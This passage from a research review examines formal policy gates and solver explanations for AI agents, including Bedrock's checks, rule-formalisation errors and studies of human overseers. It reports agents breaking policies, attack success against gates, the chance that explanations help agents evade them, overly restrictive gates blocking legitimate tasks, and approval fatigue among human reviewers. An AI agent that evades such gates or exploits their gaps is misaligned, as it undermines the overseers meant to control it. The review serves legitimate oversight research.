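| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 0% | 70.0% |
| Feedback for the rule that matched | 60.0% | 0% | 56.3% |

The rule-specific feedback looks helpful, but the gap between it and the generic message is only five tasks.

An explanation could also help an agent get around the rules, though there is little sign of this in either experiment. No attack succeeded with Ma and colleagues' full feedback. In Sankar and colleagues' runs, a language model acting as judge flagged violations of the written policy in 6.5% of conversations with explanations and 5.6% without, a difference that could be due to chance. But neither team set out to test agents that were trying to defeat the gate, and a more capable agent might make better use of the information.

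### Searching for a corrected call

Sankar and colleagues also built a program that tries to correct a blocked call by testing a list of edits to its arguments. It accepts an edit if the new call still does what the user wanted and Lean can prove that the policy allows it. For example, when an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend another 70, the program can suggest 40 if the task allows a smaller amount.

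The result is similar to an MCS made up only of facts, but the program can change only what the agent wrote in the call. In the refund case, it could replace the unknown payee with an account on file, which would satisfy R2. To satisfy R1, it could only lower the amount to $200, which the customer hasn't agreed to. A manager's approval is not an argument of the call, so the program would never suggest getting one.

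The team applied the program to 1,613 refusals from their recorded conversations. Argument values caused 252 of these, and the program found an allowed edit for 88 of them, in a median time of two milliseconds. In 64 cases, the edit sent a refund to the original payment method. The program takes the first edit that works, which may not be the smallest, and it may miss a correction that exists. It ran only after the conversations had ended, so nobody yet knows what agents would do with its suggestions.

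### Violations and task success

Most of the evaluations count violations and completed tasks. Each cell below gives the result without the gate, then with it. Sankar and colleagues' figures are for the version with explanations.

| Test | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, τ²-bench | at least 33 calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, τ²-bench airline | not measured | 74.7% → 81.5% |
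| Palumbo and colleagues, τ²-bench retail | not measured | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, τ²-bench airline | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes | improved |
| Yu and colleagues, τ²-bench retail | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes | about the same or better |
| Ma and colleagues, attacks on Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0% of attacks | 62.4% → 50.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, attacks on MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% → 0.1% of attacks | 62.8% → 53.9% |

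Sankar and colleagues' result of zero violations is guaranteed, because the same rules both block calls and define violations. Yu and colleagues counted violations with a reference version of the policy instead of the compiled rules, so they could detect violations that their gate missed, and they found some. Without the gate, the airline agent made 353 changes, of which 119 complied with the policy. With the gate, it made 116, of which 113 complied. The gate therefore prevented nearly all the violations and very few of the legitimate changes.

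Palumbo and colleagues had three stronger models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each attempt 164 tasks four times with the gate and four times without. On the airline tasks, success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% for the combinations of task and model in which the gate had blocked something, and stayed at 84.8% for the others. They did not test a bare refusal, so the experiment does not show how much the messages contributed.

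Task success is also a poor measure of rule violations. Palumbo and colleagues reviewed the retail runs without a gate and found 17 in which the agent opened product information before authenticating the customer. Thirteen of these runs still received the full score because the benchmark mostly scores the final state of the database.

Protection against attackers reduced task success more. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, one policy reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but task success without an attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Sankar and colleagues tested a gate that gave the agent no authority to change anything. It reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

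### Amazon's findings about a model's answer

The Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building AI applications, produce the most detailed logical reports of any system here, but the reports cover answers rather than tool calls. Language models first translate the conversation into premises, such as the amount of a refund, and claims, such as "the refund will go through". A solver then compares both with the rules. According to AWS's documentation, the checks return one or more findings of the following types.

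| Finding | Meaning | Details supplied |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claims follow from the premises and rules | Supporting rules, and a scenario in which the claims are true |
| INVALID | The claims contradict the rules | Contradicting rules |
| SATISFIABLE | The claims may be true or false, depending on something unstated | A scenario for each possibility |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or rules conflict among themselves | Contradicting rules |
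| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translations into logic disagree | The competing translations, and scenarios that show how they differ |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds what the checks can process | None about the rules |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | The checks could not express the text in the policy's terms | None about the rules |

A scenario is a set of values for the policy's variables. Suppose a customer asks for a $450 refund and mentions nothing else, and the shop's chatbot promises that the refund will go through. The finding is SATISFIABLE, because the refund goes through in one scenario but not in another. In the first, there is an approval, the account is on file and the customer is verified. In the second, there might be no approval. A reader can compare the two to see what information is missing. But the scenarios may differ in more ways than are needed to change the outcome, whereas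 a contrastive explanation would contain only a minimal change.

If the customer also mentions that no manager has approved, the finding becomes INVALID, with R1 listed as a contradicting rule. This is the closest any of these systems comes to reporting a core. The rules and premises together serve as the core, but AWS describes the list only as the rules that contradict the claims. That description would also fit a core with unnecessary members, or a core for just one of several conflicts.

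The chatbot's promise could never be VALID under R1 to R3, even if the customer met every condition. These rules only forbid refunds, so the solver can always find a scenario with no refund. To get a VALID finding, the shop would have to add a rule that refunds go through whenever the conditions are met. An employee who didn't know this might take SATISFIABLE as a sign of a problem with the refund.

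The checks return findings but don't block anything. The developer's own software has to decide whether to show the answer, withhold it, ask the customer for more information, or give the findings to the model so that it can write a better answer. Findings also appear when someone tests a policy, so the people who maintain the rules read them too. In *The economics of AI verification*, an AWS marketing post, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) promise "full coverage at a fraction of the cost of manual QA", but this claim doesn't show how often the findings are right.

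### Conflicts found before an agent runs

The people who maintain rules need to know about problems in a rule before a gate starts to enforce it. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a system that turns policy documents into guard code for each tool ahead of time. Yu and colleagues report that the system rewrites each guard until it passes tests based on examples of compliance and violation generated by a language model.

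Yu and colleagues' compiler checks the rules themselves, without a solver. It looks for rules that block the tool needed to satisfy them, refer to arguments that a tool doesn't have, or require confirmation for tools that change nothing. It repaired or rejected 36.7% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13.2% of those for the shop. Yu and colleagues then replay recorded conversations and flag any combination of rule and tool that would have blocked at least 90% of the calls in successful runs. No combination in the two final sets of rules reached that level, though one blocked five of the six calls to a rarely used tool. These rates are probably more useful to someone who maintains the rules than the message from any single block.

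*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does use a solver at this stage, to build tests for agents. A language model is given part of a procedural manual and produces two things independently of each other: a list of checks on the sequence of tool calls in a particular task, and a model of the tools that defines when the manual permits each call and what the call changes. In one example, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock, so a check forbids the agent from ordering a new one.

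The solver then looks for sequences of calls, up to a fixed length, on which the checks and the model of the tools disagree. Suppose the shop's manual contains R1, but the checks require only that the agent look up the account before it issues a refund. The solver could produce a sequence in which the agent looks up the account and refunds $450 without approval. This sequence passes the checks but violates the model, so either the checks are too weak or the model is too strict. The solver also looks for the opposite case, a sequence that the model permits but that fails exactly one check, so that it is clear which check to examine.

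These results are counterexamples, not cores. Each shows a specific case in which something goes wrong but does not identify which sentence of the manual the language model misread. Anand and colleagues use them in an automatic repair process and involve a person only if that fails. They have produced 285 tasks in six domains this way, some from manuals of more than 50 pages. Agreement between the checks and the model is reassuring but not conclusive, because a language model could misread the same sentence twice.

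### What reaches a person

The table lists what each system returns when it decides on a call or, in Bedrock's case, an answer.

| System | If the rules forbid it | If the rules allow it | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winston and colleagues | The call is refused | The call runs | A solver's verdict |
| Yu and colleagues | The call is refused | The call runs | A verdict from simple checks |
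| Sankar and colleagues | Failed rules, evidence and a hint | The call runs | All broken rules |
| Palumbo and colleagues | A message with advice | The call runs | A prepared message |
| Ma and colleagues | Feedback for one rule | The call runs | The first matching rule |
| Cedar | Matching prohibitions, or an empty list | Matching permissions | All matching rules |
| Bedrock's checks | Contradicting rules | Supporting rules or scenarios | Rules from a conflict, perhaps not minimal |

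None of these outputs is guaranteed to be a minimal core. Of the systems described here, only the program by Sankar and colleagues searches for corrections, and they know of no other agent guardrail that proves its repairs correct.

Agent systems explain allowed actions much less than blocked ones. Only Cedar and Bedrock return reasons when they allow an action, and Cedar's list leaves out the prohibitions that did not apply. An auditor would need those to see why nothing stopped the action. The other gates may keep a log, but the agent receives only the result of its call.

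Sankar, Palumbo, Ma and their colleagues all send their explanations to the agent and tested them only on agents, with simulated customers where the task needed one. Ma and colleagues call their decisions auditable because each has a recorded rule and properties, but no auditor took part in their experiments. Winston and colleagues and Yu and colleagues also report how their gates affected agents, not overseers. When an agent retries a call successfully after reading a hint, that shows the hint works as an instruction. A manager deciding whether the call should go through at all may need different information.

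## Can overseers tell when the formal rules or the recorded facts are wrong?

A core proves only that the formalised rules conflict with the recorded facts. If somebody translated a rule wrongly, or the database is out of date, the proof is still correct, but it is about the wrong rules or facts. AXps and corrections have the same limitation. Whether an overseer could notice the problem depends on the kind of error.

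### Three errors in the refund case

Suppose the account in the refund case is now on file and the agent again proposes a $450 refund. In each row below, the gate allows the refund although the shop would not want to pay it. The middle column gives the AXp.

| Error | Facts that settled the decision | Sign of the error in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| R1 has a limit of $2,000 instead of $200, and nobody approved | Amount, account, identity | $450 was low enough to need no approval |
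| The record contains an approval that no manager gave | Approval, account, identity | None |
| A manager approved, but the customer's bank has already returned the money | Approval, account, identity | None |

Someone who knows about the $200 limit might catch the first error. The error is easier to catch if the message includes the limit the gate applied, and easier still if it shows the original wording of R1 next to that limit, because then even a reader who doesn't know the policy can see that the two numbers differ.

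The same error is harder to notice while the account is still missing. The correct rules give two reasons for blocking the refund, but the faulty R1 leaves only one, {F3, R2}. That explanation is accurate but incomplete, so a reader would have to notice that a second reason is absent.

Overseers would notice a limit that is too low sooner. If R1 had a limit of $20, the gate would block a $150 refund for lack of approval, and the customer would probably complain. If the message quoted the handbook, the error would be obvious, because the quoted rule is about refunds over $200.

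In the second and third rows, the explanation is identical to the one for a refund the shop should have paid. The manager named in the false approval could spot it, but an auditor would have to ask the manager.

For the bank's payment, there is not even a record to check. A solver's explanation can include only the constraints the solver received, and none of them covers payments by the bank, so listing every core or every AXp would not reveal the omission. To notice it, the reader has to know about the payment already and realise that the rules leave it out.

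AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives an example of this kind, in which Amazon's own product might return VALID for a student's claim to be allowed to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. This happens if the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is fake. The translation into logic then drops the word "fake", and the solver correctly finds that students with notes may submit late. Someone who read only this finding would miss the problem, which is obvious from the student's sentence. Showing the original text with the untranslated words highlighted would be a simple precaution.

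### When the facts are missing

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* measured how agents behave when they lack the facts a rule depends on. In one of its 120 test cases, a user asks an agent to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains guidance on pay and is restricted to HR and management, but nothing the agent can see shows this. Half the cases were risky in this way, and the other half were similar but harmless.

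Five models each attempted all 120 cases, and people reviewed every run. The models broke the policy in 286 of the 300 risky runs. Adding the organisation's general rules to the prompt reduced violations to 122 of 300. The effect varied greatly between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still breaking the policy in 15 of its 60 risky cases and the small model GPT-5.4 nano in 51.

The models still didn't know which files were restricted, so many of the avoided violations probably came from general caution. The counts cover only violations, so a model that also refused harmless requests would look just as good. The models' instructions to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions may have raised both totals.

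The researchers also built a gate, Sentinel, that could look up the hidden facts. Its decisions matched the human reviewers' judgments on 93% of the runs. It missed 37 violations, mostly because its rules did not cover some unusual situations, and it wrongly stopped five harmless runs.

In the simulation, the gate blocked every violation when its data were complete. Real databases have gaps, so the researchers then deleted contacts and documents from Sentinel's data at random.

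| Entries left in the database | Violations blocked, on average |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 86.8% |
| 70% | 68.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

Deleting the most connected outside contact lowered the figure by 23.3 percentage points, while eight of the 26 entries that the violations depended on made no difference when deleted individually. Sentinel may have asked the user about some of the violations it did not block, and the researchers did not count such questions as blocks.

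However much they deleted, Sentinel never blocked a harmless action as a result, so the gaps would produce no complaints. A gate like the one Sankar and colleagues built, which refuses whenever a needed fact is missing, would bring such gaps to someone's attention. It would not help with a fact that is present but wrong, such as the false approval.

### How accurately do language models formalise rules?

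Faulty rules can also come from translation into logic, not just from typing errors like the $2,000 limit. Language models now do much of this translation, and their accuracy is hard to measure because there is usually no correct logical version to compare with.

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, avoided this problem by starting from rules that were already formal. They gave language models 587 AWS access policies, which control who may open which files. Each model described a policy in English and then, in a new conversation, rebuilt it from its own description. A solver-like tool checked whether the original and rebuilt policies allowed the same requests.

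Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rebuilt 86.4% to 93.7% of the policies correctly, except for one Claude model, which rebuilt 36.0%. Non-reasoning models rebuilt 15.4% to 45.8%. The best result came from Grok 3, a model from early 2025, so current models may well do better.

These errors were hard to detect from the English descriptions. Each model also described its rebuilt policy, and for the reasoning models this description was 90.7% to 96.0% similar to the first, even for the Claude model that got most of the policies wrong. An overseer who compares two descriptions can therefore easily miss a difference between the underlying rules.

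Amazon has published figures for its Automated Reasoning checks, whose findings the previous section described. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, first posted in November 2025, An, Bayless and colleagues report a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that only 0.6% of all decisions were wrong approvals (VALID findings for answers that were not valid). They acknowledge that this measure favors cautious systems. A checker that never approved anything would score 100%.

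The checks approved 169 of 1,131 correct answers (14.9%) and 10 of 558 incorrect ones, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. A language model wrote the rules without human review, and each approval required three translations of the answer to agree. With a single translation, the checks approved 28.0% of correct answers, but also 27 incorrect ones.

These results cover the whole process, so they don't show how many individual rules were wrong. The researchers also made the incorrect answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition from a correct one. Real chatbots may make mistakes that are harder to detect.

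Other evaluations reveal even less about individual rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar. They then replayed recorded runs to see what the rules would have blocked. Agents had tried to change a record in 259 of the runs on ordinary tasks, and the rules would have blocked 253 of those runs.

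All of these blocks may be correct. The two rules that applied most often required the agent to restate which patient it was dealing with and to get confirmation before any change. The recorded agents had no reason to do either. But a faulty translation that blocked every change would have produced nearly the same figures.

### Automatic checks on a translation

A program can check some translations of rules into logic without a correct version to compare them with. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had language models turn 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, translate the logic into English, and then turn that English back into logic. An SMT solver checked whether the two logical versions were equivalent. If they weren't, a language model tried to find and repair the faulty step.

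To see whether this worked, the researchers used a separate, smaller language model to compare each law with its English back-translation. Rules that failed the solver's check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed.

They point out that a rule can pass this check and still be wrong, because both logical versions can contain the same mistake. The faulty R1 would probably pass. Translated back into English, it would be a rule about refunds over $2,000, and formalising that sentence would give $2,000 again. Neither step uses the handbook, so the solver would find the two versions equivalent. Comparing the back-translation with the original wording would reveal the error.

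*FOL-Proof* (2026) does start from the original sentence. It derives the sentence's possible readings and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. Otherwise it reports that it found no match or could not decide. If it could process a sentence like R1, it should reject the $2,000 limit, but it would not reject a reading that the grammar allows and the shop didn't intend.

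### Conflicts that expose a translation error

Sometimes a core itself exposes a mistake in the rules. The checks by An and colleagues produced one from the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy begins with the broad statement that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they did not travel. Exceptions come later in the document, and the language model failed to connect them with the opening. It produced these two rules:

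- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not entitled to a refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is entitled to a refund.

Someone then tested the policy with a passenger who did not travel because the airline had denied them boarding. The finding was IMPOSSIBLE, with both rules listed. In this test, an overseer who read the two rules side by side and had some idea of what the airline meant could see, without using formal logic, that the second should be an exception to the first.

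This reveals only errors that cause a conflict. If the model had left out the second rule, the checks would have found that a passenger who was denied boarding gets nothing, and they would have reported no conflict. The $2,000 limit doesn't conflict with anything either.

Fixing the airline's policy took a person several hours. On 62 test questions and statements, the checks approved 20 of the 44 correct answers with the revised rules, up from 11, and none of the 18 incorrect ones, down from two. About two-thirds of the tests were available during the revision, so results might be worse on new questions.

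Some of the problems were in the policy itself. For instance, it offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim it. Someone at the airline has to decide that before any translation of the rule can be correct.

Amazon's software uses fixed templates, such as "if … then …", to display the rules in English for people who don't read logic. An and colleagues consider careful inspection of every rule a strong guarantee of correctness, but they admit that inspection is difficult when many complex rules interact. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. The guarantee also depends on whether reviewers can work out what a set of rules allows.

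### Two experiments on reading formal rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested this ability with signal temporal logic (STL), which expresses requirements about how things change over time, such as "at some point in the first 20 steps, the robot reaches the flag". They also examined 25 papers that claimed temporal logic is easy for people to interpret and found that none had tested the claim on people.

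They asked 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods, to judge rules for a robot playing capture the flag on a grid. The robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into opponents, who did not move. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position and a set of rules, and chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that follows the rules wins.
- No plan can follow the rules.
- Some plans that follow the rules lose.

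The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But the rules were safe in half the cases, so always answering that they were safe would have given about 50%.

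Most of the errors were dangerous. Participants were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win but usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A reviewer who checks R1 by imagining an ordinary $450 refund to an honest customer could make the same mistake.

Participants preferred the English text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. Those who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though their scores varied a lot. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

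The follow-up study, also titled *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), used active learning, a teaching method in which students work on examples themselves, to try to improve accuracy. For a similar game, 55 new participants each judged ten sets of rules, this time choosing only between "safe" and "unsafe". In two of the three conditions, participants first had to draw paths for the robot that followed the rules. They needed three winning paths to answer "safe" or one losing path to answer "unsafe". In one of these two conditions, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

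| Condition | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. The overall average of 65% can't be compared directly with the 45% from the first study, because there was one fewer wrong answer to choose and the rules were different. These figures leave out eight people who gave up on the task.

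Without feedback, 34% of the paths that participants drew broke the rules. But when the rules were unsafe, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that followed the rules. They had found three ways to win, but this did not rule out a way to lose.

One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted to be caught. An overseer could similarly read a refund policy by imagining an agent that wanted to lose the shop's money. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people used to looking for loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, and having software automatically show reviewers unusual cases.

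There seems to be no direct replication of either study. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reported a more encouraging result. People with no training in logic successfully matched temporal-logic queries about a simulated car's behaviour with English descriptions. But they only had to choose from four options, which is much easier than working out everything a set of rules permits.

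Siu and colleagues found a similar contrast in older data from students and researchers who already knew temporal logic. Those participants judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula, and they did better than the participants in the capture-the-flag study. Their training and the choice of only two answers may explain some of the difference. Still, checking one case against a rule is a smaller task than checking all cases, and a rule such as R1 is simpler than most of the formulas in these experiments. The results therefore suggest more caution about reviewing whole policies than about reading a three-line core.

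### Showing what the rules allow

PolicySummarizer, the tool that Vatsa and colleagues built, does the work of checking all cases for the reader. In one example, a musician wants to publish certain songs and lyrics and nothing else. The policy consists of a statement that allows access to everything and another that denies access to everything except two groups of files. PolicySummarizer combines the statements and displays the names of the files that remain accessible:

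`(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)`

This means MP3 files in one folder and text files in another, where `.*` stands for any characters. The tool first computes an exact pattern, which for this small policy has more than 4,000 characters. A language model then shortens it, and the tool counts how many file names, up to a maximum length, match both versions. If the overlap is too small, the user gets the exact pattern instead.

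That check is necessary because the shortened pattern doesn't always match the exact one. Of 546 AWS policies, it matched perfectly for 497 but had practically no overlap for 27. Users can also choose to accept less than a perfect match, in which case the summary may be slightly wrong.

The researchers tested the tool on 41 graduate students and software engineers. In the first task, participants had to list everything that a policy allowed. The policy contained several restrictive statements as decoys and one broad statement that opened all the storage. In the second task, participants compared an old and a new version of a policy and listed which files had become accessible and which had become inaccessible. The versions looked different but allowed exactly the same requests, so the correct answer for both lists was "none".

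| Question | Reading the policy itself | With PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy allow? | 61.0% | 100% |
| Name an accessible file outside the reports folder | 70.7% | 85.4% |
| What has become accessible? | 43.9% | 95.1% |
| What has become inaccessible? | 39.0% | 92.7% |

All the improvements except the one in the second row were statistically significant. Some of the gain could come from practice, because everyone answered questions about the same policies twice, first without the tool and then with it. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have raised the last figure to about 70% at most, but they assume that practice helps equally on every question. Comparison with a second group that answered twice without the tool would have been better evidence.

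People without PolicySummarizer, like those in the STL studies, often made mistakes when they had to work out the consequences of rules themselves. Better wording alone is unlikely to solve this, since the English version in the 2023 study didn't help. PolicySummarizer's users were probably so accurate because the tool had already computed the consequences.

PolicySummarizer's users also had an easier task in another way. They only had to report what a policy allowed, which the tool more or less showed them, while the STL participants had to decide whether the rules were good enough to win the game. The PolicySummarizer study doesn't show that users would have objected to a policy that allowed too much. But people can't easily object to a permission they haven't noticed, and 39% of participants failed to list the full access in the first task when they read the policy itself.

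For the shop, a similar summary could be one sentence, such as "Without a manager's approval, the agent can refund up to $2,000." A solver can get this number by finding the largest refund the rules allow when *approved* is false. If someone introduced the mistake while editing the policy, a comparison with the old version would list refunds over $200 and up to $2,000 as newly allowed without approval. A manager who had never seen a logical formula could catch the error from either message before the agent paid anyone.

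The other two errors would remain hidden. A false approval doesn't change what the rules allow, and a summary of the rules can include only things the rules have variables for. To discover that customers are being paid twice, somebody has to look at information the gate never receives, for example by comparing last month's refunds with the bank's list of returned payments.

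## Do explanations of conflicts help people decide better?

No experiment seems to have tested whether a minimal core helps a manager judge a blocked tool call. The closest experiments are in automated planning, where people choose among goals that they cannot all meet, and software shows them which goals conflict. In the largest of these studies, people with explanations chose significantly better in two of three tasks. But they had up to half an hour for a single problem, whereas people who approve an agent's actions often decide within seconds.

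### Conflicts between goals

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions to meet a set of goals. If there is too little time or fuel for all the goals, somebody has to decide which to give up. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Shopping doesn't conflict with the other two, but dinner and the match are both in the evening, so the parent has to give up one of them.

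Planning researchers call {dinner, match} a minimal unsolvable goal subset. It is an MUS in which the goals are the soft constraints and everything else, such as opening times and the number of cars, is a hard constraint. The MCSes are {dinner} and {match}.

In each round of these experiments, participants select the goals that the plan must meet, and the software reports whether this is possible. They can then ask, for example, why the plan leaves out the dinner. The software might answer that adding it would mean giving up the match, or that they can add it without giving up anything. Participants then make a new selection.

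Each goal is worth a fixed number of points, and participants earn more money if they collect more points. The points let the researchers measure how good a selection is. People who plan for themselves have preferences instead of points, and they may still be working those preferences out.

### Results with and without explanations

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) describes a pilot with six planning researchers. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reports a later, much larger study of members of the public recruited online, with 100 people in each of three tasks. Only half the participants could ask the software questions.

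| Task | Main limits | Goals | Conflicts | Advantage of the group with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Fuel for two trucks | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes onwards |
| Parent's Afternoon | Opening and pick-up times | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Rovers (a vehicle on Mars) | Resources and times for sending data | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

The group with explanations had the higher average score throughout all three tasks. In Transport, the groups made similar progress at first, but the group without explanations slowed down earlier. In Rovers, the group with explanations was ahead early on, but the other group had almost caught up after 30 minutes (p = 0.88).

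Experience seems to have helped in Rovers, which had by far the most conflicts. People who had already used the tool for another task did better than newcomers. When Eifler and colleagues compared only experienced users, the advantage of explanations was larger, though still not significant. The researchers had invited these users back after they made progress on an earlier task, so they may also have already been better at such problems.

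Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness in every task, including Rovers, where the explanations made little difference to the final scores.

When the group without explanations described what they would have liked, 16% of their answers were questions about conflicts between goals. Another 14% were questions about the task itself, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came, which a list of conflicts doesn't answer. Similarly, a manager at the shop might understand that R2 and F3 conflict with the refund but not know what "on file" means.

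### People who never asked a question

Eifler and colleagues excluded participants in the group with explanations who never asked a question. They couldn't do the same in the other group, where nobody could ask questions. In a note on this exclusion, they report a dropout rate of 25% for first-time users and 0% for returning users.

This could make explanations look useful even if they had no effect. Suppose that a quarter of people make little effort and reach 40% of the maximum score, while everyone else reaches 80%. The group without explanations averages 70%. If the people who make little effort also ask no questions, the group with explanations loses them and averages 80%. The explanations would appear to add ten percentage points.

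The bias could also go the other way, if some people asked nothing because they could solve the problem without help. The researchers excluded people who hadn't seriously attempted the task, which should have removed some of the low-effort participants from both groups. The possible bias also makes the Transport result hard to interpret. The group without explanations may have slowed down because it lacked information, or because it still contained more people who had given up.

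Comparing everyone by the group they were originally assigned to would avoid this problem. It would also be more relevant to a shop that adds explanations to its gate, because some managers won't read them.

### Diagrams and example plans

The software in that study listed conflicts as text. Such lists can get long with 102 conflicts, so in *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (2026), Schmalz, Groß and colleagues tried a diagram. It had a column for each conflict, a bar chart of how many conflicts each goal was in, and a grid showing which pairs of goals often appeared in the same conflict.

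The researchers also tested whether the software needed to compute an example plan in each round. Computing a plan took 25 seconds on average and up to five minutes. A selection of goals is possible exactly when it contains no complete conflict, so a program with a full list of conflicts can check the selection within seconds. One advantage of an example plan is that it may also meet goals the user didn't ask for.

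The researchers compared three versions of the tool, with 30 people each:

- the original, with text and example plans
- a version with the diagram and example plans
- a version with text and no example plans.

All participants watched a video, passed a comprehension check and spent up to 20 minutes on each of the three tasks. Neither the example plans nor the diagram gave a consistent advantage. People with example plans did significantly better than people without them in one task, but the paper identifies it as Parent's Afternoon in one place and Transport in another. People with the diagram rated the answers to one type of question as more helpful, but their scores were no better.

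With about 28 people per group after exclusions, the study could detect only large effects and would probably have missed a difference of less than about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Participants may also not have fully understood the diagram, as Schmalz and colleagues suggest. Everyone received some kind of explanation, so the study does not retest whether explanations are better than none.

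### Answers from a language model

Fouilhé and colleagues gave 131 people 15 minutes to work on a harder version of Parent's Afternoon, with 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. The best selection left out six goals, including one of the most valuable, so participants couldn't find it just by starting with the goals worth the most points.

One group chose questions from a fixed list and received answers built from templates. The other could type questions in their own words or click on suggestions, and a language model turned the solver's results into a reply. (Whether such replies stay true to the solver's results is a separate problem.)

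| | Templates | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 65 | 66 |
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Average time in minutes | 14.0 | 13.9 |

The difference in scores was not significant. Scores varied enough that the language model's true effect could plausibly be anything from about one point worse to nearly two points better. Participants who had the language model did give the explanations significantly higher ratings on both questions about helpfulness. They preferred having it, and it may have saved them effort, but there is no good evidence that it improved their decisions.

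The number of questions is also misleading, because one question could lead to many checks. People who had the language model often asked whether they could add any other goal and keep the ones they had, and the software then checked each remaining goal separately. They asked an average of 11.4 questions, which led to an average of 41.7 checks. A person can use such answers to find a better selection of goals without learning why any of them conflict.

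In the language-model group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). There was no such relationship in the template group. More motivated people may have both asked more questions and tried harder, so the correlation doesn't show that asking the language model more questions helps.

Both groups in this study received explanations, because Fouilhé and colleagues thought the 2022 study had already settled whether explanations help. They again excluded people who never used the explanations, but this time from both groups.

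Ratings and performance can also improve together. When Vatsa and colleagues gave people computed summaries of access policies, accuracy rose a great deal, as the previous section described, and the average rating of mental effort fell from 5.17 to 3.27 out of 7. Their tool computed the answer, while people in the planning studies still had to find a good selection themselves.

Other research measures only which explanations people prefer. In *Explainable agency* (2024), Blom, Singh and colleagues simplified the proofs of a reasoning system that looks for events such as illegal fishing. Participants preferred fairly detailed explanations to the simplest ones, as long as the low-level logical steps were removed. This finding is useful for wording a core, but it doesn't show which explanations lead to better decisions.

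### Approving requests all day

Participants in the planning studies had a reason to examine the conflicts, because better selections earned them more money. Someone who approves an agent's actions may see dozens of requests a day, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

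According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they seem to examine a plan more closely than a single command.

A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

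The company published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Still, the decline over a session suggests that people weren't reading each prompt carefully. None of the prompts explained a rule conflict, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an explanation would have helped.

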